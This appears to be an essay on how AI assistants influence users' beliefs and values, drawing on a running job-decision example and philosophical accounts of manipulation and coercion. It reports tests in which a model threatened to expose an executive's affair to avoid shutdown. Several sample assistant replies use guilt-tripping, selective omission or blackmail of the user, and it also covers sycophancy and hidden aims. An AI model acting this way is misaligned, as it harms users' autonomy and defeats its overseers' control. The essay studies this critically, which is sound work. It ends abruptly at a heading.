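# Acceptable and value-altering influence by AI assistants: criteria and evidence

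## Kinds of influence and what they can change

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions and hold conversations. Each runs on a large language model, which its developers train on vast amounts of text. People first used assistants mainly for work, and many now ask them about health, money and personal decisions. The answers can change what people believe or do, and sometimes what they care about. Some of these changes are clearly help and some are clearly manipulation, but it can be hard to tell the two apart and to decide when a change in someone's values is still their own.

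The question concerns a large part of the world's population. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, though its method can count the same person once for each account or device (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

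### One question, five replies

Dana's father has heart failure and lives alone, twenty minutes from her flat. A firm four hours away has offered her a more senior job that pays 20% more, and she has to answer by Friday. She explains this to an AI assistant and asks whether to take the job.

The assistant might reply: "The fastest train takes four hours each way. The offer letter allows two days a week of remote work. Your father's clinic makes home visits to patients who live alone." This is informing, which means giving true and relevant facts without steering the user towards a particular choice. Avoiding steering is harder than giving true and relevant facts, because the assistant has to choose which facts to include. If it left out the home visits, every sentence would still be true, but the reply would steer the user towards staying.

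Or it might reply, "Here is a message accepting the job, ready to send. If you would rather decline, tell me and I will draft that instead." This is nudging, which means changing how options are presented to make one more likely to be chosen, without removing any options or making any of them much harder to choose. Declining takes Dana one more line of typing. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish nudging from manipulation because nudging changes how the choice is laid out. Some of the same researchers had been warier in 2024, when *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues) listed defaults like the ready-made message among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion.

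A third reply takes a side: "I think you should turn it down. You told me you would regret missing your father's last good year more than you would regret a slower career, and you said that similar jobs come up most years. If I have misread either point, my advice changes." This is persuading, openly trying to change someone's mind by reasons and honest appeals that the person can weigh. Dana can see which way the assistant is pushing and can check what it is pushing with. The appeals may carry feeling. Her father's fear of being alone is a relevant fact, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation takes emotion into account. (They call this kind of influence "rational persuasion" and use plain "persuasion" as an umbrella term that also covers manipulation, as do several of the experimenters.)

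A manipulative reply might instead say, "A loving daughter wouldn't need to ask. Picture him on the kitchen floor, calling your name, while you sit four hours away counting your bonus." Manipulating someone means influencing them by getting round or corrupting their judgment. This reply gives Dana almost nothing to assess, and it makes weighing the offer feel like a betrayal, so that she stops. It also makes very few claims that could be false. Deceiving her would mean intentionally causing a false belief, for example by telling her that her father's doctor expects him to die before Christmas when the doctor has said no such thing. Both Google DeepMind papers class deception as a special case of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, including whether it has to be hidden.

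For the last reply, suppose that Dana has given the assistant access to her email, and it writes, "Decline tonight, or I will send your present manager everything you have written about him, and send the new firm your medical records." Coercing means getting someone to act by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. The threat doesn't impair Dana's judgment; she gives in because she understands her situation. A program that can only produce text has little to threaten anyone with, and in 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues described coercion by AI as largely hypothetical. Assistants have since gained the ability to send messages and buy things on a user's behalf. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with help from more than 100 experts, lists blackmail among the possible tactics of such systems.

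Real conversations mix these kinds of influence. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and then shame the client's body. The labels therefore fit individual remarks better than whole conversations, let alone whole products.

### Belief, choice, preference, value

All five labels describe how an influence works, which is separate from what it changes. Dana may gain a new belief, that the clinic makes home visits. She may make a different choice and send the refusal without changing her beliefs. She may form a new preference, a ranking of particular options, which may be shallow and short-lived. She may now prefer staying to taking this job, for example, but no longer prefer it next month. Or she may change a value, a lasting principle by which she judges many options and situations. If she comes to hold that family obligations outrank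 advancement, the change will show later in decisions unrelated to this job.

Preferences and values are easy to confuse because both show up as choices. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticizes formal models of preference for recording what a person chose but not why. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and without knowing those reasons, one can hardly predict how a preference will extend to a new option. Dana's refusal is equally consistent with love for her father and with a dislike of risk.

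*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) defines a shallow preference as something a person wants, such as one colour of sweet over another, and a deep value as something the person wants to want on reflection, such as being just. This makes approval part of what "value" means, which is awkward for judging influence, because someone can acquire a lasting principle that they would reject if they saw how they acquired it. That is perhaps the case that matters most. It seems better to use "value" for a lasting principle whether or not the person approves of it, and "endorsement" for a person's approval, on reflection, of a preference or value, or of the process that produced it.

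In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. When the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings did not change after discussions with the second chatbot. The persuading chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them, but the researchers report checks that rule out drift as the explanation.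 However, the results cover only judgments of the cases discussed. A person can come to judge one manager more harshly without caring more about fairness, so the results do not establish the change in "moral values" that the title claims.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to measuring values. In one of their test cases, which resembles Dana's, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying with a partner who likes where they live now. They had 200 American adults write advice on such dilemmas. For one dilemma, three quarters of the participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Compared with those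 who read the summary, those who had talked to a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale towards personal aims such as achievement, relative to social ones such as caring for others. After the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

The experiment, then, changed how much weight participants gave to values at the moment of judging, but probably not their lasting principles. This is only partly reassuring for Dana, because if she writes to the firm straight after the conversation, even a brief shift would last long enough to affect what she writes. The participants were advising strangers, and people may be harder to sway about their own lives. Still, the finding makes it hard to believe that an assistant can avoid influencing someone merely by taking no side.

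### A changed value is not yet a wrong

The way an influence works does not determine what it changes. Suppose that Dana has always expected other commitments to fit around her career, and an assistant tells her openly that it thinks this is a mistake. It reminds her that her father turned down promotions to bring her up, and asks what she would think if a brother in her position left. She argues back, refutes one of its points, and thinks it over overnight. Over the following months she gives family obligations more weight in many kinds of decisions. The assistant has helped to change one of her values in a way that people thank friends and teachers for, and it is hard to say what it did wrong.

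Now suppose Dana books a hotel near the hospital because the assistant falsely tells her that only one room remains at that price. She still cares about the same things, but the assistant has cheated her.

A value-altering influence is therefore not necessarily unacceptable, and an influence that leaves values alone may still be bad. Whether an influence changes values still matters, because a value acquired through trickery goes on to shape many later decisions, whereas the hotel trick costs a night's money. A new value also changes the standard by which Dana would judge the conversation afterwards. If the assistant had used guilt to make her put family first, she might well be glad of it later, but her gladness would be weak evidence that the method was acceptable.

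### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues divide harm according to the same two questions. Process harm lies in how someone influences a person, by bypassing or wearing down the person's judgment. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does.

Honest persuasion does no process harm on their account, but it can still end badly. An assistant may use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the person may go on to develop an eating disorder. Their account also requires the argument to suit its audience. Using medical terms that Dana cannot follow to argue for staying would count as manipulation in the guise of argument.

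Manipulation, by contrast, always does process harm in this scheme, whether or not it succeeds. If the kitchen-floor reply gets Dana to stay, and staying turns out to be the best decision of her life, she has suffered no outcome harm, but the assistant has still bypassed her judgment. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that influence towards healthier behaviour or better learning can use manipulative means, and that the ethical problem remains when it bypasses reasoning or consent. Both Google DeepMind papers call the wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it.

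Akbulut and colleagues have a practical reason for counting even a failed attempt, like the one Dana laughs off, as harm. Before a model's release, testers can observe what the model does far more reliably than how it will affect its users. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, they measured process harm by the frequency of manipulative moves and outcome harm by changes in belief or behaviour. The frequency of manipulative moves did not consistently predict those changes. Changes in belief are a loose measure of outcome harm, since a changed belief may be an improvement, but the result suggests that a test for one of the harms can't replace a test for the other.

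### Where an assistant's influence comes from

Part of it comes from training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable. They then adjust it to give answers that people like, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. But people can prefer answers that aren't good for them. If users in Dana's position rate soothing answers above accurate ones, the model learns to give soothing answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that such methods may reward models for manipulating users. The best-known symptom is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

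The company that deploys the assistant then adds its own instructions, usually in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally never sees. These instructions can restrain an assistant or direct it to influence the user. Rahman and colleagues used a system prompt to keep three commercial models from recommending anything, while Akbulut and colleagues used one to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal. A hidden aim is a goal that the assistant pursues in a conversation and that the user is not told about. Many possible hidden aims are commercial, and Bengio and colleagues report that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI chats.

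A hidden aim may not show in the wording. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of thirty experts, describes an assistant that prompts its user to stand up. The prompt serves the user if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same prompt may be exploitative manipulation if it mainly serves an insurer's rules on customer behaviour. Similarly, we would judge Dana's ready-to-send acceptance differently if a recruiter on commission had paid for it, and she could not discover the payment by reading the message more carefully.

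Memory of the user is another source of influence. An assistant that remembers past conversations can choose the reasons that bear on Dana's life, and El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in that alone. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, should hear the arguments for taking a break. But the assistant may also learn from those conversations that Dana gives in when she feels guilty. It is uncertain how much tailoring adds to an influence. Some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues review found a gain of about three percentage points, and others found little or none.

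Assistants can also influence people through trust. Fluent, responsive text can lead people to treat it as the work of someone who understands them, even when they know better, and Klenk argues that this makes them more willing to defer to it. Trust also makes people more willing to consider honest arguments, but it is risky because it builds gradually. People who rely on an assistant tell it more, which leaves them more vulnerable, and Jenkins and colleagues suspect that slight, persistent influences may be more dangerous than overt attempts because they accumulate unnoticed.

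### Researchers disagree about the boundary

The definitions above are working definitions, and no settled test supports them. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often contrast manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They call the distinction contentious in practice. Researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

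Whether the kitchen-floor reply counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Dana may recognize that the assistant is playing on her guilt and still give in. That isn't manipulation if she has to be unaware of it, but it is if bypassing her capacity to reason is enough, as Akbulut and colleagues hold. Developers and regulators have to draw a line while the definition is still disputed, and Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. For example, a filter that blocked every appeal to Dana's feelings for her father would also block the honest case for staying.

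## Philosophical accounts of manipulation and coercion

People who call an influence "manipulation" are usually both describing it and objecting to it. Philosophers mostly treat these separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, distinguishes an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when and why are they wrong?). Defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder is wrongful homicide, would answer both at once, but it would prevent us from citing the manipulativeness of the kitchen-floor reply as a reason for condemning it, because we would have to condemn the reply before we could call it manipulative. The philosopher Allen Wood therefore prefers definitions that pick out objective facts about a situation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in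 *Manipulation* (2025), also defines manipulation before judging it. In his view, a doctor who manipulates a patient into avoiding a serious health risk may have acted well, but the influence is still manipulation.

### Getting round reason, or staying out of sight

Hardly any everyday manipulation fits the natural idea that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without any input from their deliberation. Guilt trips, nagging and flattery all work through what the target thinks. The kitchen-floor reply, for example, gives Dana a picture and an accusation, and she thinks about both. Subliminal advertising would fit the idea if it worked as people imagine, with a message flashing past and making the viewer want a Coke without any reasoning.

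We could broaden the account to cover any influence that brings something non-rational into deliberation. It would then include the reply to Dana, but also dressing up for a job interview, which tells the interviewer very little about what the candidate is usually like. It would also include appeals to the Golden Rule, since they ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of an act. If we answer that some emotional appeals are rational, we need to say which ones, and that is nearly the question we started with.

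In Massimo Renzo's version, manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypassing it. They intentionally interfere with that ability so that their targets either do something they have no good reason to do or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits Dana's case well, but it leaves open whether the reasons that count are the ones she has based on her current beliefs or the ones she would have if she knew everything relevant.

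Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Their definition covers the ready-to-send acceptance that a recruiter secretly paid for.

A lot of manipulation is done openly. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb explodes, and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater would start a war. People often cite it as a model of political manipulation, yet it appeals to fear openly. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone has an obvious intention. Secrecy makes manipulation easier to carry out and harder to resist,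 but it doesn't seem necessary.

### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, began from the idea that mental states have ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. In Noggle's account, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Iago does this to Othello by arousing false suspicions and jealousy. The kitchen-floor reply does it to Dana by evoking more guilt than her situation warrants and an image that crowds out everything else.

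Noggle judged manipulation by the influencer's own ideals, just as whether someone is lying depends on what they believe. Others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. On Noggle's version, someone who sincerely thinks that Dana ought to feel crushing guilt doesn't manipulate her by making her feel it. And if an assistant's language model has no view about how guilty she should feel, that version gives us nothing to compare her guilt with.

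The best-known difficulty for the trickery account is manipulation that works through pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in because he needs his cheap room in a hard-drinking fraternity house. His housemates can pressure him without giving him any false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. Klenk also describes a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats his cooking. Both cases look clearly manipulative, but it is hard to find a trick in either.

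Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King considered such cases in 1986. In their example, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will clearly be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. They place manipulation in the middle of a scale of pressure that runs from rational persuasion, which exerts none, to coercion. This accounts for Taylor, but not for pure misdirection, in which the victim feels no pressure at all. Most writers on pressure therefore claim only that it is one way of manipulating. In 1978, Joel Rudinow had already defined manipulation as either deceiving someone or playing on their weaknesses. His definition classifies more of the cases correctly, but it doesn't explain why such different things both count as manipulation.

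Noggle's 2025 book offers an explanation he calls the Mistake Account, in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure induces akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment. The worn-down parent, for example, knows that the phone is a bad idea and buys it anyway. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) presents the theory's four main elements as part of a debate with Shlomo Cohen, who published a rival book within months of Noggle's. De Marco and Davies, who edited the debate, write in *Manipulation* that they plan a further issue for March 2027 with replies from four other philosophers.

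The claim about akrasia is the most doubtful part of the account, and Cohen has challenged it. If Taylor would have to drop out of college without the cheap room, drinking with his housemates may be his best option, in which case he makes no mistake in choosing it. Noggle could reply that Taylor faces a bad bargain and isn't being manipulated, but then the account would exclude much ordinary peer pressure. The account may also understate the wrong of manipulation, because people who discover they have been manipulated often feel violated, and being led into a mistake may not fully explain that feeling.

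### Indifference and disrespect

Klenk thinks manipulators share an indifference to whether their method helps the target see good reasons, rather than a common aim. A persuader who found that an argument showed the listener no reasons would switch to another method, while a manipulator would keep using it as long as it worked. Klenk compares this with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth rather than opposed to it. Displays of emotion can also reveal reasons, so honest displays are not manipulative on this account.

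Klenk's account of manipulation covers both trickery and pressure. It also covers a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment. The voters believe something true for good reasons, so accounts that define manipulation as trickery don't count this as manipulation, but Klenk thinks it is.

But Klenk's test counts too much influence as manipulation. Klenk accepts that a marketer who puts up a poster describing a medicine's real benefits needn't care about her readers' ends. Suppose she chose the poster because it outsold a jingle, and would have used the jingle had it sold better. Her readers received only true and relevant reasons, yet by Klenk's test she manipulated them. Klenk also requires that the method actually reveal reasons. Taken literally, this means a sincere adviser who explains badly would count as a manipulator.

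Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) called an act manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. But shouting "Brake!" at a cyclist engages no reflection and isn't manipulative. *Defining Manipulation*, the opening chapter of his 2025 book, instead describes manipulation as influence that doesn't *respect* this capacity, a definition that excludes the shout. In *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), an American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview, he demonstrates manipulation by saying that he worked on the book for fifteen years and that if people don't like it, he will be so dispirited that he doesn't know how he and his two children and two dogs will cope.

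The new wording fits more cases, but to apply it we must already know which influences are disrespectful, and that is much of what an evaluation has to determine. Sunstein partly concedes this when he writes that his preferred definitions contain something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. He also says that no definition captures all of manipulation, and he mainly wants one that can support a legal right against its worst forms.

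Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. An influence may exploit a vulnerability, lack transparency, have effects that the target doesn't want, or depart from what people expect in the situation. The more of these features it has, and the more strongly it has them, the closer it comes to the clear cases of manipulation. Anne Barnhill's more practical advice is to find the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. That seems right for assistants. We can object to the kitchen-floor reply because it exploits Dana's guilt and displaces the facts she needs, without deciding whether manipulation has to be secret.

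### True statements, misleading selection

Suppose instead that an assistant has concluded that Dana should take the job. It gives her several sound arguments, and everything it says is true. It has also read in her father's clinic notes that he fell twice this autumn, but it doesn't mention the falls because it judges that they were minor and that she would make too much of them.

In Sunstein's example of deceiving someone with true statements, a seller tries to mislead a buyer by stressing that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. Dana's case differs because the assistant is trying to convince Dana of something it takes to be true.

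Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a thesis.
2. The persuader holds the thesis to be true and rationally justified.
3. The persuader knows of some true information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately keeps the information back, for fear that it will mislead.
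5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect this.

In Breakey's example, Anna argues for a strongly pro-choice position on abortion but doesn't tell Bob certain facts about fetal development, because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

The conditions allow ordinary argument. Anna may put her best points first, skip a counterargument when time is short, and leave out what she knows Bob already knows. Jurors expect lawyers to leave things out, and customers expect the same of salespeople. But lack of time is no excuse in a long or repeated discussion, and disclosing an awkward fact in the fine print doesn't excuse Anna if she put it there to hide it.

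The rival accounts differ greatly on the silence about the falls. The silence puts no pressure on Dana, and it works through her reasoning rather than bypassing it, so calming down and thinking again won't protect her. By the assistant's own standards, she ends up with a true belief and gives each fact its proper weight, so it is hard to identify a fault under Noggle's 1996 account. On an objective version of that account, the fault could be that she has failed to attend to something relevant. The silence most easily counts as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, because the selection of facts works only while Dana is unaware of it.

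Breakey thinks rational manipulation wrongs people in three ways. First, they haven't consented to it, and it depends on their not knowing about it. Second, it treats them as poor reasoners whose conclusions someone else should arrange. Third, it takes over a decision that belongs to them, which even a much better reasoner has no right to do. The resulting belief is also fragile. If Dana's father mentions the falls at Christmas, she may doubt the assistant as well as the whole case for the job.

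One objection is that Dana could have asked. Breakey replies that people often don't know there is anything to ask about, and that persuaders usually present themselves as giving the whole case. A more serious objection is that true beliefs matter, and that Dana may decide better without the misleading fact. Breakey allows that this might justify silence in rare and urgent cases with very high stakes. For other cases, he points out that people who manage others' beliefs tend to overrate their own judgment. His argument from consent seems the strongest, because it holds even if the assistant is right about the falls.

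Rational manipulation is the hard case for a fluent assistant because a well-organized answer looks complete whatever it leaves out. It is also unclear what users expect an assistant to tell them. Breakey discusses a doctor who recommends a treatment. Patients expect doctors to concentrate on the medical science, but they may also expect to hear anything they would find relevant, because doctors have a duty to obtain informed consent. A general-purpose assistant is in much the same position. A shop's chatbot is closer to a salesperson, as long as customers know it belongs to the shop.

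A single reply rarely shows whether the assistant left something out to save space or to steer the user. Breakey's conditions suggest two checks. If the assistant still hasn't mentioned the falls ten messages later, when it has plenty of room and Dana is weighing her father's safety, brevity no longer explains the omission. And if telling Dana "I left out some facts that might have put you off" would undo the omission's effect on her, that effect depended on her ignorance.

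### Threats, offers and the baseline

Coercion does not require trickery, and Klenk points out that a coercer gives the target a good reason to comply. Coercion also does not remove every alternative, since, as Sunstein notes, a person threatened with a legal fine can pay it. The definition therefore requires that the target have no *acceptable* alternative, and someone has to judge what is acceptable. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver propose that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them.

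Offers, like threats, can be very hard to refuse, so the strength of an influence isn't enough to make it coercive. On the usual view, a threat makes people worse off if they refuse, and an offer does not. This requires a baseline for "worse off", which is difficult to specify. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" uses the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. These two meanings can give different answers. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what would otherwise happen, but a threat compared with what the owner morally ought to do. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* argues for a moral baseline, set by what the target has a right to.

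The same words can be an offer or a threat, depending on what the company has promised. Suppose an assistant holds two years of Dana's notes on her father's medication and tells her it will delete them on Friday unless she buys the paid plan. If she signed up for a free trial that ends on Friday, this is an offer, though perhaps an unkind one. If the company promised to keep her notes, it is a threat.

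A companion app might turn cold every evening and promise to be warm again if the user stays another hour. Regular users expect the coldness, so if the baseline is what they predict will happen, this is an offer rather than a threat. That seems wrong, because a company could then turn its threats into offers by treating people badly for long enough. A moral baseline avoids this problem, but it requires us to know what users are entitled to before we can say whether anyone threatened them, so coercion turns out to be a less purely factual matter than Wood would like.

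In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models handling email for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models don't blackmail anyone in these tests.

### Influence without clear intentions

Most of the accounts above describe a manipulator who acts intentionally. Noggle's manipulator tries to make a person fall short of an ideal, Renzo's interferes on purpose, and Breakey's deliberately withholds evidence. If manipulation requires such an intention and language models have none, the kitchen-floor reply isn't manipulation, however it affects Dana.

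Even in humans, manipulation can involve little intention. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want people to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Young children can also manipulate people before they can form elaborate plans. But Joan and the children want something, and it is unclear whether a language model does.

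The encyclopedia entry discusses an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that sell more. It may settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. We could conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, that the design isn't manipulative, that it is manipulative only in a looser sense, or that careless designers are responsible. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts from the person affected. On its account, manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains. Technology can enable injustice whether or not it has intentions, so applying this account requires a theory of injustice but not a theory of machine minds.

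Klenk's account seems well suited to machines because it requires only a lack of concern. But a system that cares about nothing never chooses a method *because* it reveals reasons, so a strict reading would classify every influential answer from such a system as manipulative, including an accurate train timetable. To avoid this, "concern" has to mean something we can find in how a system behaves or how its developers built it.

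*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, calls a system manipulative if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would increase its reward in training. The words "as if" let researchers study how the behaviour varies without settling whether machines have minds. Suppose that an assistant uses guilt on users whom guilt has moved before, flattery on others, and plain facts on those who respond to neither. Its method then depends on what works on each user. Researchers can test this by changing the user's history and running the conversation again, which nobody can do with a human manipulator.

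Defenders of intent can reply that this is too broad. Some orchids attract wasps by resembling female wasps, and they too act as if they meant to deceive, but we call that deception only in a loose sense and don't blame the orchid. The reply is fair about blame, but Dana can have good reason to avoid an assistant, and a developer good reason to retrain it, even if the assistant isn't to blame.

The functional account also misses some cases. A model might produce one guilt-laden sentence without any incentive, just because its training text contained many like it, and the sentence could affect Dana just as much. The word "covertly" also excludes open guilt trips, which is the same problem that arose with hidden influence. And an incentive shows only what training rewards, not what the model has learned. It seems best to identify manipulation by how an influence works on the person, to treat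 incentives and "as if" behaviour as evidence that the model will repeat it, and to consider intention only when assigning blame. The European Union's AI Act likewise doesn't require human intent.

### For her own good, or at her request

The encyclopedia entry describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a guilt trip to keep her away. The manipulation benefits her and supports her own decision, so it is hard to say that the friend acted wrongly on balance. Still, an honest way of helping her would have been better if there was one, which suggests that something counted against the guilt trip. According to Renzo, this is because the friend still imposes an end on her, even though that end is for her to get what she wanted.

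Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two grounds for objecting to manipulation. The Kantian ground is that manipulation denies people agency and insults their dignity. The welfare ground is that people generally know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so replacing their choices tends to make their lives worse. An assistant that has read years of a user's messages may have information about the user that the user has forgotten, and in some matters it may better predict what the user will regret. As this advantage grows, the welfare argument against well-meant manipulation weakens, and the objection has to rest more on the user's agency.

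Some philosophers do not accept a general presumption against manipulation. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation needn't undermine autonomy, since the target still chooses, and that courtship may require some of it. Cohen thinks it isn't typically bad, because people constantly use small non-rational influences to put one another at ease. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Part of this dispute is about how to define the word, because Cohen counts many harmless influences as manipulation that others would not.

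Baron's position fits the cases better than a blanket verdict for or against manipulation. She holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, which circumstances can cancel or outweigh. A feint in football cancels it, so the player has nothing to apologize for. When an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden, the need to find the bomb outweighs the presumption but does not cancel it, so the interrogator should have used an honest method had one been available.

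Consent usually cancels the presumption against manipulation. Suppose Dana asks an assistant to shame her into running every morning. She knows the method, chose it, and can call it off. On the hidden-influence account, this is no longer manipulation. On the trickery account, it may still be manipulation if the shame is excessive, but it is hard to see how it wrongs her.

However, her consent covers only what she understood. Agreeing to be shamed about running doesn't permit the assistant to shame her about her father, and she can accept a company's general terms without learning which of her weaknesses it will use. Consent obtained by manipulation is doubtful too, as medical ethicists have long held about patients. She must also remain able to withdraw her consent. Shaming that only gets her out of bed leaves her free to end the arrangement, but if it makes her too ashamed to do so, her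 original request no longer justifies it.

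## When a change of values is a person's own: arguments and models

A year after asking the assistant about the job, Dana puts her family before her career in most of her decisions, and she is glad to. She never asked the assistant to change what she cares about, so we need something other than her consent to tell whether the new value is her own.

Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, or self-government. A value can be a person's own without being good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), people can govern themselves without being able to tell right from wrong. Even a perfect test of whether a value is Dana's own would therefore not show whether she is right to put her family first.

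### Endorsement and history

People have desires about their own desires, and in 1971 Harry Frankfurt built an account of free will on this fact. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so she can understand her patients, without wanting to act on it. An addict who hates his addiction wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) explains that Frankfurt calls this stronger kind of desire a second-order volition. If the unwilling addict takes the drug anyway, he can say he was moved by "a force other than his own", a phrase quoted in course notes from Pomona College.

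On this account, Dana's concern for her family is hers if she wants it to guide her, and she does. But the assistant could have produced both the concern and that wish. We could ask whether she approves of the wish, and then whether she approves of that approval, with no obvious place to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* gives two of Frankfurt's replies. He first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments", and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. Satisfaction ends the regress, but a thorough manipulator would leave Dana feeling no resistance.

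Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is glad of his craving but would take the drug even if he weren't. As Scanlon explains, this addict is responsible for taking the drug but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Dana could be in a similar position if guilt would make her put her family first whether or not she approved. Her approval would then be little evidence that she controls what she does.

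Perhaps we should look instead at how she came to hold the value. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman asked whether people act freely if their desires lack a "pedigree of authenticity", and in 1991 he proposed a test for it. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her judgment of the process must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and her ability to reflect must not have been disabled.

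If Dana reread the conversation and saw that the assistant had described her father on the kitchen floor because guilt had worked on her before, she would probably object, however much she liked the outcome. Christman's test is easier to apply to conversations with assistants than to most other influences, such as upbringing, because the conversations leave a transcript. But a transcript may not reveal a hidden aim, and Dana has to judge it with values that the conversation may have altered. Christman's condition on reflection is meant to deal with this, but to apply it we must already know which influences disable reflection.

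A preference can pass both tests and still look suspect. In Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when limited options shape it like this without the person noticing, and he contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can get. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion app every evening, sees less of his friends, and comes to think friendship is overrated. The app has never told him anything false or criticized his friends. He approves of his new outlook and doesn't mind how he acquired it, yet he might soon drop it if an old friend moved back to town.

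Adapting to fewer options isn't always a fault. Someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming, and her love of it is real. It seems more useful to ask what narrowed the options. If the app narrowed the man's options by taking up his evenings, the company can't cite his contentment in its defence.

### Approval before and approval after

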